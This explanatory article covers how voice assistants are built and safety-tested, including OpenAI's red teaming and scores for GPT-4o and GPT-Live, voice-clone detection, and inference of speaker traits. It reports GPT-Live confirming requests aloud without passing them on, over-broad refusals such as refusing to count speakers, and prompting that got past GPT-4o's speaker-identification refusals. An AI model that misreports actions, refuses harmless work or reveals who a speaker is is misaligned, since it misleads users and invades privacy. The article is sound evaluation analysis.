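# Safety testing of real-time voice assistants: impersonation, voice cloning and other risks of spoken conversation

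## How spoken assistants work

In a real-time speech mode, a user and an AI assistant hold a live spoken conversation. On the newest systems, either can interrupt the other. By July 2026, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new family of voice models. That figure includes dictation, where a user speaks a message instead of typing it, so the number who hold spoken conversations is presumably smaller.

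Typed chatbots can already give dangerous advice, and speech adds other risks. An assistant might speak in a real person's voice, guess at a user's background from their accent, or sway a listener by its tone when the same words on a screen would not. These risks depend a good deal on the assistant's design, which determines how much of the user's voice reaches the model that composes the answer and how much control that model has over the output voice.

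Developers have used three designs, and a made-up example helps to tell them apart. A man who has had a few drinks picks up a box of sleeping tablets and asks a voice assistant, slurring slightly, "Can I take two of these". He pauses for a second to think, then adds, "if I've had some wine?"

### The cascaded system

A cascaded voice assistant runs three models in sequence. A speech recognition model turns the user's audio into text, a text model like those that answer typed questions writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model turns that reply into spoken audio. The original ChatGPT voice mode worked this way, and OpenAI now calls its responses slow and stilted, since each model had to wait for the one before it.

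The text model receives the question without the slurring, pitch or accent, and without any clue to whether the speaker is the same person who was talking a minute ago. A pharmacist at a counter would notice that the customer was drunk, but the text model's only evidence of drinking is the word "wine". *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an engineering account from inside OpenAI, lists tone and pacing among the cues that cascades ignored.

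This loss also protects against some risks. The text model cannot recognise a speaker by voice because it receives only text. The chain also cannot accidentally switch to the user's voice, because the last model receives only text and speaks in whatever voice the developer gave it. A developer could, however, deliberately install a copy of a real person's voice. Because the reply exists as text before it becomes sound, ordinary text filters can check it before it is spoken.

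### The turn-based speech model

A turn-based speech model is a single model that takes in and produces audio but waits for the user to stop speaking before it answers. GPT-4o, the 2024 model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, is the standard example. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that a single neural network handles all of the model's inputs and outputs, whether text or sound. GPT-4o responded to audio in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at the fastest, which OpenAI compares to human response times in conversation.

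Here the model does receive the slurring, along with the man's accent, his apparent age and the sound of the television in the background, though it may not use this information. The model also controls its own delivery, so it can slow down or soften its tone for someone who sounds frightened.

Both gains also create risks. A user can now play the model a recording and ask who is speaking, or how intelligent the speaker sounds. The model can also change voices, and it can speak erotic or violent material expressively. OpenAI thought such material might be more evocative or harmful in speech than in text.

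That last risk follows from how such a model generates speech. GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece continuing everything before it. In a spoken conversation, that includes recordings of the user. OpenAI gave GPT-4o its normal voice by placing a sample of the chosen voice in the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, and training the model on ideal answers in that voice. The model thus learned to speak like a short sample, and the user's speech is another sample in the same sequence. This is probably why GPT-4o, on rare occasions in testing, answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

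OpenAI looked for unexpected failures partly through red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Red teamers often attempt a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Typed jailbreaks depend on wording. A speaker attacking a cascade can also vary little except the wording, unless they trick the speech recogniser into transcribing something else. When the answering model takes in audio directly, an attacker can also vary the delivery and background noise.

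GPT-4o's design still handles timing badly. A small separate model, the turn detector, uses silence to detect when the user has finished, and the large model cannot start until then. In the example, the detector may treat the one-second pause after "two of these" as the end of the question, so that the assistant starts to answer before the man has mentioned wine. If the developer makes the detector wait longer, every reply becomes slower. Uberti and Malkani present this as a dilemma with no good setting, and background noise makes it worse.

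### Telling one voice from another

A developer whose model can speak in many voices needs to check which one it is using. OpenAI and others allow their assistants to speak only in fixed voices, called preset voices. Speech in any voice other than the one the developer set is called unauthorized voice generation. To detect it, software has to measure how similar two voices are.

The usual tool is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. Developers train a neural network to compute similar lists from recordings of the same person, whatever the person says, and dissimilar lists from recordings of different people. Real embeddings have a hundred numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

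Each list can be treated as an arrow in space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. Computing it means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the lengths of both arrows.

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + a_3b_3}{|a|\,|b|}, \qquad |a| = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2}$$

The result is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. Suppose the preset voice has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and the assistant produces one clip with the embedding (2, 2, 1) and another with (2, −2, 1). All three arrows have length 3. The first clip scores (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or about 0.89, against the preset voice, and the second scores (4 − 2 + 2) / 9, or about 0.44. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.75, the software passes the first clip and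 blocks the second.

The developer has to choose the threshold, since the formula doesn't set it. At 0.95, the software would also block the first clip, which may have been the right voice in an excited tone. At 0.40, it would let the second clip through. The choice depends on which error the developer considers worse. Developers can track these errors with two measures: recall, the share of wrong-voice clips that the detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

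In another invented example, a test has 1,000 clips, of which 20 are in the wrong voice. The detector flags 25 clips, including all 20 bad ones, so recall is 20/20, or 1.0, and precision is 20/25, or 0.8. If only 2 of the 1,000 clips were bad and the detector caught both, with the same five false alarms, recall would still be 1.0 but precision would drop to 2/7, or about 0.29. A detector's precision on a test set full of deliberate violations can therefore be much higher than in ordinary use, where violations are rare and most alarms may be false.

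Embeddings can also help with speaker identification, which means recognizing who is talking from their voice. A system can do this by comparing a recording with the stored embeddings of known people. Voice cloning means making synthetic speech in a person's voice from a recording of them, and researchers can score a clone by how similar its embedding is to the original's. The score is only one neural network's measure of similarity, so a clone that scores well may still fail to fool someone who knows the person well.

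### The full-duplex model

A full-duplex model is a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI released one, GPT-Live, in July 2026. Audio goes into the model continuously, without passing through a turn detector, while the model generates its own output. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

The model no longer has to reply when the man with the tablets pauses. It can stay silent, or say "mhmm", until he mentions the wine. If he then talks over the answer because he has picked up the wrong box, the model receives his words while it is still speaking and can stop mid-sentence.

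The published evidence that this works better comes from OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI's release for outside developers, reports that the model scores 30 percentage points higher than the company's GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a benchmark of pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. Speak, a language-learning company, found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. These improvements are what one would expect from the design, but independent measurements would be stronger evidence.

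OpenAI's GPT-Live handles quick conversation itself and delegates questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a text model. At launch, that model was GPT-5.5; developers who build on GPT-Live can choose GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. Uberti and Malkani explain that when a call begins, a server opens a session with the text model and loads the conversation's initial context, so this doesn't cause a delay later. Delegated requests travel separately from the audio, so a slow search doesn't freeze the call. GPT-Live keeps the conversation going until the result arrives, then works it into its speech.

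The choice of text model also affects safety, because delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). The handover can also fail. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that some developers found GPT-Live-1 would confirm a request aloud without passing it on. A caller could then believe a booking was under way when no other model had received the request.

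Delegation also brings back part of the cascade. A text model works on written messages, but a full-duplex conversation does not come divided into messages, so OpenAI's server has to derive them. It uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The newest message stays provisional, because its wording and even its speaker may change as more audio arrives, and the server makes it final once one speaker has held the floor long enough. A substantive interjection should often become a message, but a brief "okay" from the assistant while the user is talking should not necessarily become one. In one of the two delegation modes open to developers, the developer's own application has to supply the conversation context. In either mode, GPT-Live receives the man's slurring, but the model that looks up whether the tablets are safe to take with wine probably never does, unless GPT-Live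 describes it in words.

Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure depend on the same derived messages, and Uberti and Malkani describe a trade-off in when to finalise them. A server that finalises messages early produces fragments, while one that waits delays everything that depends on them. In a cascade, a filter could work on the reply before anyone heard it, but a full-duplex model may start speaking before the filter has run.

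During a long call, the record of the conversation eventually outgrows what the model can hold. The system then condenses the record, loads the condensed version into a second copy of the model and switches to that copy with no audible gap, so the model continues from a shortened account of the earlier conversation.

Natural timing may also encourage emotional reliance, which developers' policies define as unhealthy attachment to or dependence on the assistant. An assistant that murmurs agreement and waits patiently is more pleasant to talk to than one that interrupts. When OpenAI announced GPT-Live, it also announced longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance.

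### Which products use which design

In November 2026 ChatGPT still offered all three designs. Its Standard option transcribes the user's speech before generating a response, Advanced is the turn-based speech model, and Live is full-duplex. Since a rollout that began on October 15, Live has run on an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, or a smaller version called Quip, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI has scheduled Standard and Advanced for retirement on December 11, 2026. Live video and screen sharing will stay on Advanced after that date until Live can support them, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*.

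McNeal also repeats OpenAI's claims that voice use has nearly doubled since GPT-Live came out and that nearly all of ChatGPT's voice users are now on it. Safety results for GPT-4o, which include some of the most detailed that OpenAI has published on speech, therefore concern a design that most of those users have stopped using.

Google's Gemini Live does not use a separate voice model. In July 2026 it ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which handles audio, video, images and text with one set of weights, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, a report in the Chinese business press. The same report describes the voice model behind Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as natively full-duplex, so OpenAI is not alone in that approach. xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 scores 86.9 on a voice index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of the 83.2 that Diario TI gives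 for GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra. However, a system's design can't be inferred from its quality score.

Some businesses that build their own voice agents still use cascades. OpenAI's guide for moving to GPT-Live has a separate path for developers who start from a cascade, which OpenAI calls a "chained pipeline". One healthcare customer reported deleting 23,000 lines of code when it gave up its cascade.

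## How developers test a voice assistant before release

The easiest way to test a speech model is to reuse its developer's existing tests for typed chat. Software reads the prompts aloud, the model answers, and software checks the words of the answer. OpenAI tested GPT-4o this way in 2024, alongside months of red teaming. In July 2026, it added recordings of real users for GPT-Live. OpenAI designed these tests and ran them on its own models. The scores depend heavily on which prompts it picked and on how much of the sound reached the model and the grader.

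### Red teaming GPT-4o

More than 100 people from outside the company tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. Together they spoke 45 languages, and their fields included chemistry, law and child safety.

Testing took place in four phases. In the first, 10 people tested early versions of the model in conversations of one prompt and one answer. In the second, 30 people tested versions with the first safety measures, and some conversations ran over several turns. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards on a model that could now also produce images. The testers in these three phases used an internal tool. Only in the fourth phase did testers, again 65 of them, talk in real time to near-final versions through the iPhone app, as customers would. Until then, testers could easily have missed a weakness that shows up only in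 live conversation, such as the model giving in when someone keeps talking over it.

OpenAI asked the testers to attack the safeguards and look for unexpected abilities. Their topics included erotic and violent content, fraud, impersonation, guesses about a speaker's traits, and users treating the model as a person. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't reliably measure how often the failure happens, because the count depends on how long people try and what they think of trying. OpenAI therefore turned some of the discoveries into repeatable, scored tests. It also reused red-team material with a variety of voices to check that the safeguards worked consistently across speakers.

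METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that assess AI models, also examined GPT-4o. They began after OpenAI had released the model with text output only, and tested skills such as software engineering and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Their results do not apply to how the model behaves in speech.

### Typed tests read aloud

OpenAI used Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model, to convert its existing typed test prompts to audio. GPT-4o answered them in audio, and OpenAI transcribed the answers and scored the transcripts with its standard text classifier. This last step is transcript grading, which means judging a spoken answer only by its words. OpenAI made an exception where the sound itself mattered, as in tests for voice cloning.

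The method allows a clean comparison because the model gets the same words twice, once typed and once spoken. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 95% of the typed prompts and 93% of the spoken ones. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained into the model through text carried over to speech. That seems broadly right, since a model that lost its safety training whenever someone spoke to it would have scored far below 93%. But unsafe answers still rose from 5% to 7%, and without the number of prompts, readers can't tell whether that increase is more than chance.

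OpenAI also varied the user's voice, using Voice Engine to read prompts in three of its own voices and in 27 voices sampled from English speakers from many countries. On four standard tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the 27 voices, but not significantly so. Its refusals didn't vary with the voice either. This is decent evidence that the model treats different English voices alike when the words are the same and clearly spoken. It doesn't show how the model handles accents in other languages or differences in how people from different backgrounds phrase things.

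OpenAI acknowledged several limits of this method. Some text, such as equations and computer code, doesn't work when read aloud, and a wrong test answer may be due to Voice Engine rather than GPT-4o. Synthetic speech may also differ from what users send. The test may miss intonation, emotional colouring, background noise and other people talking, all of which could change the model's behaviour. A transcript of the model's output leaves out sound effects, background noises and any switch to another voice. OpenAI built a separate audio classifier to detect when the model used the wrong voice.

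Voice Engine would read the question from the man with the sleeping tablets, "Can I take two of these, if I've had some wine?", in a fluent, sober voice, without his slurring or his pause. A model could score perfectly on this test version and still respond badly to the man himself.

A transcript also leaves out how the assistant's answer sounded. "I'll always be here for you" gets the same grade whether the assistant says it briskly or in a tender near-whisper, though the near-whisper is much more likely to encourage attachment. Transcription can introduce errors too. If the assistant says "fifteen milligrams" and the software writes "fifty", the grader marks a safe answer as dangerous, and the opposite mistake would hide a dangerous one. Transcript grading should work well for instructions on making a weapon, because nearly all the harm is in the words. It should work worst for erotic speech,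 emotional reliance and manipulation, where much of the harm comes from the delivery. A developer could measure how much worse by having people listen to a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the transcript grades.

OpenAI also did not extend the result on refusals to other abilities. It ran 22 tests of GPT-4o's medical knowledge entirely in text, and noted that those results still needed to be checked in speech.

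### Two new tests for GPT-Live

OpenAI built two tests for GPT-Live based on how people use voice. The first uses recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, after OpenAI removed personal information. The second uses synthetic speech, which OpenAI made by generating prompts from its safety policies and converting them to audio. These prompts target difficult cases and the boundaries of what the policies allow.

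Both compare the new models with the ones behind Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live-1, the larger model, went to paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini to everyone else. OpenAI ran the tests with delegation switched on, as in the product, so some scores may partly reflect the text model behind GPT-Live.

The scores for the larger model were as follows, with 1.00 as the best possible result.

| Category | Recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
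|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

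OpenAI doesn't define the scores in the card, but they are presumably the share of answers that comply with its policies, since it scores similar text tests that way. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a language model grades each reply, and the emotional reliance test checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. If the voice scores mean the same thing, Advanced Voice Mode broke policy in 26% of its answers about illicit behaviour on the recordings, and GPT-Live-1 in 3%.

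The large improvement on illicit behaviour accounts for nearly all of the larger model's progress on real recordings. Its average score over the six categories rose by about 4 points. Without illicit behaviour, the average barely moved, from 0.918 to 0.922, because a gain on self-harm and a loss on emotional reliance almost cancelled out. On synthetic speech, the average over the same six categories rose by 22 points. The recordings support the claim that GPT-Live-1 became much safer on illicit behaviour and, less strongly, on self-harm, whereas the synthetic results alone would suggest that it became much safer across the board.

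The smaller model shows a similar pattern. On recordings, its scores improved from 0.60 to 0.94 on illicit behaviour, from 0.81 to 0.92 on self-harm and from 0.78 to 0.84 on mental health. Its scores in the other three categories stayed level or fell slightly.

OpenAI expected the two tests to give different results. It says that strong results on synthetic speech indicate that safety training works for clear, deliberately constructed risks, but that these results may not carry over to real use. The recordings are often more ambiguous, have longer conversation histories, and include users who keep trying to steer the model towards an unsafe answer. OpenAI also says that failures on the recordings can be subtler and less severe.

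Test prompts written from a policy can differ from what real users say. For example, a prompt based on a policy about emotional reliance might be "Promise me you'll never leave, you're the only friend I need," which a model can learn to recognise as a test. A real user might talk about her day for forty minutes, mention that her sister hasn't called, and remark that these chats are the best part of her evening. Her last remark doesn't look like a test, and the right reply depends on everything she said before it.

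### How the choice of prompts affects the scores

OpenAI warns that neither set of scores describes ordinary use. It deliberately chose hard prompts and did not weight them by how common each kind is in real conversations. A score of 0.82 on emotional reliance therefore doesn't mean that 18% of conversations go wrong.

The real number of failures depends on how often users reach moments as difficult as those in the test, a figure the GPT-Live card doesn't include. If, for illustration, 150 million people used voice in a week and one in 10,000 of them reached such a moment, there would be 15,000 such moments. A failure rate of 12% would then produce 1,800 bad answers a week, and 18% would produce 2,700. If such moments were a hundred times as common, those totals would rise to 180,000 and 270,000.

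Developers can estimate how common a problem is by sampling live conversations after release. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI distinguishes these online measurements from offline tests close to a worst case. It reports early online results on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. For GPT-Live, OpenAI says its monitoring makes such measurements possible, but the launch system card includes no results from them.

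The choice of prompts also favors the new model over the old one. OpenAI built each category of the recordings test around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal answers. Suppose two equally good models each mishandle 10 prompts in 100, with no connection between their mistakes. If a tester gives both models the 10 prompts that the old one mishandled, the old model will score 0 out of 10 if it repeats its mistakes, while the new one will score about 9 out of 10.

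The real distortion must be smaller. Advanced Voice Mode scored as high as 0.96 on these prompts, so many of its less than ideal answers evidently still counted as safe. The bias still favours GPT-Live and may explain part of the jump in the illicit behaviour score. The emotional reliance score fell despite this bias.

For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI published both how often the model was safe and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests. The GPT-Live card includes only safety scores. A model that refused every question about chemicals, locks or medicines would score very well on illicit behaviour, but it would not help pharmacists, locksmiths or worried parents with legitimate questions. GPT-Live-1's score of 0.97 could therefore reflect better judgement, more caution, or both.

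### Did GPT-Live receive the recordings as sound?

OpenAI's description of the recordings test leaves it unclear whether GPT-Live received the users' audio. After the privacy steps, OpenAI writes, "We then transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response". Taken literally, this could mean that the model received only the transcripts.

The literal reading has some support. OpenAI says it feeds the speech in the synthetic test to the model as audio, but does not say this about the recordings. Privacy would also be a sensible motive, since deleting a name from a transcript is easier than disguising a voice.

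Other details in OpenAI's card suggest that the model received audio in both tests. OpenAI calls both tests "voice-native" in the heading and the user prompts "real audio examples" in the text. It also introduces the synthetic test as similar to the other one except that the audio prompts are artificial, which would be an odd description if only one test used sound. Perhaps the model received the recording and the grader received the transcript. OpenAI may also have had a synthetic voice read the transcript, to protect the user's identity while still giving the model audio. The card's wording doesn't rule out any of these readings.

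Whether GPT-Live received audio or only transcripts hardly matters for illicit behaviour, since a request for help with a burglary is the same request in any tone. It matters a great deal for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. A user who insists that she is fine while sounding close to tears is a much harder case in audio than in text, because a transcript leaves out her tone. If GPT-Live received only transcripts, the test measured how it handles what real people say aloud, including half-sentences and changes of subject, which typed prompts would not reveal. It did not measure how the model responds to a distressed or drunken voice.

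OpenAI also doesn't specify whether people or software graded the answers, whether the graders worked from audio or transcripts, or how often two graders agreed.

A recorded prompt can't react to the model being tested. In a live conversation, users respond to a full-duplex model's murmurs, pauses and interruptions as they speak. Someone who recorded a conversation with Advanced Voice Mode was responding to a different assistant with different timing. If GPT-Live says "mhmm" halfway through, the recorded user carries on as before. Fixed prompts can test what the model answers, but testing how it handles a live exchange requires a person or a second program that plays the user.

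### The fall on emotional reliance

GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88, so policy-breaking answers rose from 12 to 18 in every 100. OpenAI calls this a slight regression that is not statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of prompts or name the statistical test.

Two scores on a limited set of prompts will differ somewhat by luck. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. If each model answered its own separate set of n prompts, the standard error of the gap would be

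$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12 + 0.82 \times 0.18}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2532}{n}}$$

A gap is usually considered significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Setting 0.06 equal to 1.96 standard errors and solving for the number of prompts per model gives about 270, so a gap of 0.06 would have been significant with more prompts than that. OpenAI reports that it wasn't significant, so the emotional reliance set probably had fewer.

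The evaluation may have used far fewer prompts. Both models presumably answered the same ones, so the gap can be tested using only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If the models differed on 15% of the prompts, a total of about 160 prompts would be enough to make the gap significant. But the recordings produce 12 comparisons between old and new models, and correcting for all 12 in the simplest way would raise the number needed to nearly 600 prompts per model.

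A "not significant" result from a small test set is weak reassurance. If there were 100 prompts per model, treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4. The data would be compatible both with no change and with a new model that fails more than twice as often as the old one. OpenAI would need about 550 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 0.88 to 0.82, and with 270 it would miss such a fall half the time.

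The contrast between the two tests is much harder to attribute to chance. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 gained 19 points on synthetic speech but lost 6 on recordings. A 25-point difference would be significant with only a few dozen prompts per model in each test. The smaller model gained 17 points on synthetic speech and stayed at 0.78 on recordings. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance improved behaviour on prompts written from the policy but hasn't visibly improved it on prompts from users. Emotional reliance is also each new model's lowest score on recordings.

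One possible reason is how OpenAI builds such tests. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, its offline tests typically consist of very long conversations in which earlier models have already behaved badly. If the GPT-Live recordings work the same way, the new model enters a conversation in which the assistant has been acting as a devoted companion for half an hour, and has to behave differently. The recordings would then be harder than synthetic prompts, which might include no such history, and arguably closer to how attachment develops.

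### GPT-Live-1.1

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects the company's safety reports, lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, the October update. The Russian-language news site kv.by reports that the new models broadly match their predecessors on safety but do worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI intends to find out why and improve the scores in later releases. The article gives no figures, so the declines could be slight or serious.

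Diario TI, citing an analysis by i-SCOOP, describes the four regressions as significant. It reports that they affect the version in ChatGPT, while the version for outside developers did better than GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, yet it describes the two versions as the same model. Different instructions or settings could explain the difference, since a model told to be warm and chatty may give different answers from one told to take restaurant bookings. If so, a safety score applies to a model in a particular product, and a developer who reads only the favourable results could be misled about how safe the ChatGPT version is.

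In the July result for emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored below Advanced Voice Mode on recordings, and its successor reportedly scores lower still. Either fall alone might be due to chance or a changed set of prompts, but two in a row, in the category where OpenAI had announced special monitoring, look more like a trend. How much weight that deserves depends on the size of the second fall.

According to kv.by, OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1.1 without the safeguards used in the public product. Those safeguards can steer or end a conversation, so ChatGPT's users should see fewer failures than occurred in the tests. The safeguards are probably better at detecting an explicit threat of self-harm than dependence that develops gradually, perhaps without a single alarming sentence.

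OpenAI also tested whether the new models admit their own mistakes, which matters in a voice assistant because the user often has no screen to check. On programming tasks, GPT-Live-1.1 admitted a problem more often than its predecessor, while the smaller version, Quip, did slightly worse. With internet access switched off, the order reversed, as Quip improved and the larger model got worse.

### What OpenAI left to red teamers

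Internal and external red teamers attacked GPT-Live in several languages, with the safeguards around the model switched off. They began before the model had any safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline for comparison with two later rounds. OpenAI used the early findings to focus its efforts on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It reports that the model complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* also lists psychosis, mania and violence among the areas that OpenAI's new audio tests and internal red teaming covered.

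OpenAI concludes that the later rounds showed its fixes to be robust, but it does not report the number of testers, hours, attempts or successes. Its conclusion could rest on weeks of attempts by many skilled people or on an afternoon of attempts by a few. OpenAI gave more detail for GPT-4o, describing the team and the phases of testing.

OpenAI assessed catastrophic risks mostly by reasoning from the models' limited capabilities. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, judged that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement without delegating to another model. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because GPT-Live is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Relying on the text model's safeguards for delegated work seems reasonable, because the danger of, for example, instructions for making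 a pathogen comes from their content, which that model's own tests cover.

In 2026, OpenAI published less about the risks that come from the voice itself than it had in 2024. For GPT-4o, it gave scores on detecting a wrong voice, refusing to identify speakers and handling questions about a speaker's traits, and it measured how much the model could shift political opinions. For GPT-Live, it lists most of these only as topics for red teamers. OpenAI doesn't define one of the new topics, "child-coded voice", in the card. The term could mean users who sound like children or an assistant that does.

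| Risk | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-Live (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in spoken answers | Score | Scores by category |
| Refusing harmless requests | Score | No score |
| Emotional reliance | Signs of attachment during early testing, no score | Scores |
| Speaking in the wrong voice | Score | Red teaming only, under voice cloning |
| Impersonating someone | Red teaming only | Red teaming only |
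| Identifying a speaker by voice | Score | Red teaming only |
| Guessing traits from a voice | Score | Red teaming only |
| Treating accents differently | Comparison across 27 English voices | Not listed |
| Noise and poor audio | Anecdotal findings | Red teaming only |
| Interruptions | Anecdotal findings | Not listed |
| Political persuasion | Measured effect on opinions | Not listed |
| Scams and fraud | Red teaming only | Red teaming only |
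| Child-coded voice | Not listed | Red teaming only |

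## What the assistant infers from the user's voice

A voice carries information that the speaker didn't choose to reveal. Pitch and rhythm give clues to age, sex and mood, and vowels give clues to where someone grew up. A speech model that takes in audio receives these clues too, and can use them without special training. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models pick up links between voices and personal facts while training on large amounts of varied audio. For example, if hundreds of interviews in the training data open with a host greeting the same senator, the model could learn to associate her name with the voice that answers.

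A general speech model has no stored voice embeddings to search, so it can name a speaker only from its training or from earlier in the conversation. This mostly puts people with many public recordings at risk of being named. For private individuals, the greater risk is that the model guesses their traits. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) treats a profile of inferred traits, such as age, accent and profession, as a privacy risk alongside voice matching. For example, if only one Scottish vet in her sixties lives in a Spanish village, those guesses identify her about as well as her name would.

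The same clues can lead to unfair treatment. An assistant may give two people different answers to the same question because they sound different, even though neither asked it to guess anything about them.

### What OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to infer

In 2024, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to make "ungrounded inferences", which are guesses about a speaker that audio cannot support, such as their race, religion, intelligence, occupation, political views or criminal history. If asked about traits that audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, GPT-4o was supposed to give a hedged answer, such as "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

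Under its rules, GPT-4o should identify people from the words in a recording but not from the sound of a voice. If a user played a stranger saying "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln, whose Gettysburg Address begins that way. If the user played a celebrity saying a random sentence, it should refuse to name the speaker. A cascade could also name Lincoln, since the transcript is enough.

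Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals to identify a speaker rose from 0.83 to 0.98. Correct answers to permitted requests, like the one about Lincoln, rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the released model still refused about one in six questions it should have answered. On questions about traits, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.84. That score combines refusals with hedged answers, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were minor ones, such as refusing to describe an accent, and how many were the kind OpenAI wanted to prevent, such as rating a stranger's intelligence from her voice.

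### Naming speakers despite the refusals

Training a model to refuse to identify speakers doesn't remove its ability to recognise their voices. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) used simple prompting to get past GPT-4o's refusals and played it clips of 12 public figures. They took the clips from videos released after the model's training data ended, and discarded any clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the transcript. With this prompting, GPT-4o refused at most 16% of the requests for any one person. Among the clips it answered, it named Donald Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 12% of the time. Recognition only roughly matched fame, since GPT-4o recognised Grant Sanderson, who makes YouTube videos, more often than Barack Obama.

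These figures don't include how often GPT-4o gave the same names to the wrong people, so a model that answered "Donald Trump" too readily would also score 100% on his clips. Even so, results this high for several people are hard to explain by guessing. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) also suggests that GPT-4o can recognize speakers. The model refused 89.5% of the benchmark's speaker-recognition questions and was right whenever it answered.

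The refusals can also be too broad, covering tasks that threaten nobody's privacy, such as counting the people in a recording. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that the model refused this and most other tasks concerning speakers.

### Guessing traits

Developers differ widely in what they train their models to refuse. Wang and colleagues asked 13 models about eight personal traits of the speakers in 22,064 clips of real speech, mostly from public lectures. They took the trait labels from public records and existing datasets.

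| Model | Gender: correct / refused | Income: correct / refused | Weight: correct / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 4% / 63% | 0% / 94% | 0% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 2% | 7% / 61% | 3% / 44% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 96% / 0% | 61% / 0% | 40% / 0% |

Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored a surprisingly high 61% on income, and Wang and colleagues found signs that it used the audio. But another model, MERaLION, scored 52% even though the distribution of its answers was almost the same as when it received empty audio. A model that favours one income bracket can score well if enough of the speakers are in that bracket. Accuracy on such a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model detected anything in the voice.

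Some models are poor at identifying accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three open speech models on synthetic recordings, asking them to choose among six accents. The best model was right 25% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing, although it identified gender correctly 98.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simple defence, instructing six models not to infer personal attributes. The average refusal rate rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income and from 1% to 32% for age, but stayed below 1% for gender. Perhaps the models had not learned to treat gender as private. Many users might not consider it private either, since people reveal it whenever they answer the phone. Inferring gender is more objectionable when a company stores the guess or changes its service because of it.

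### Answers that change with the voice

In a 2024 test, OpenAI compared average results for 27 English voices with those for its own three voices and found no significant difference. Averaging could have hidden a drop limited to a few accents.

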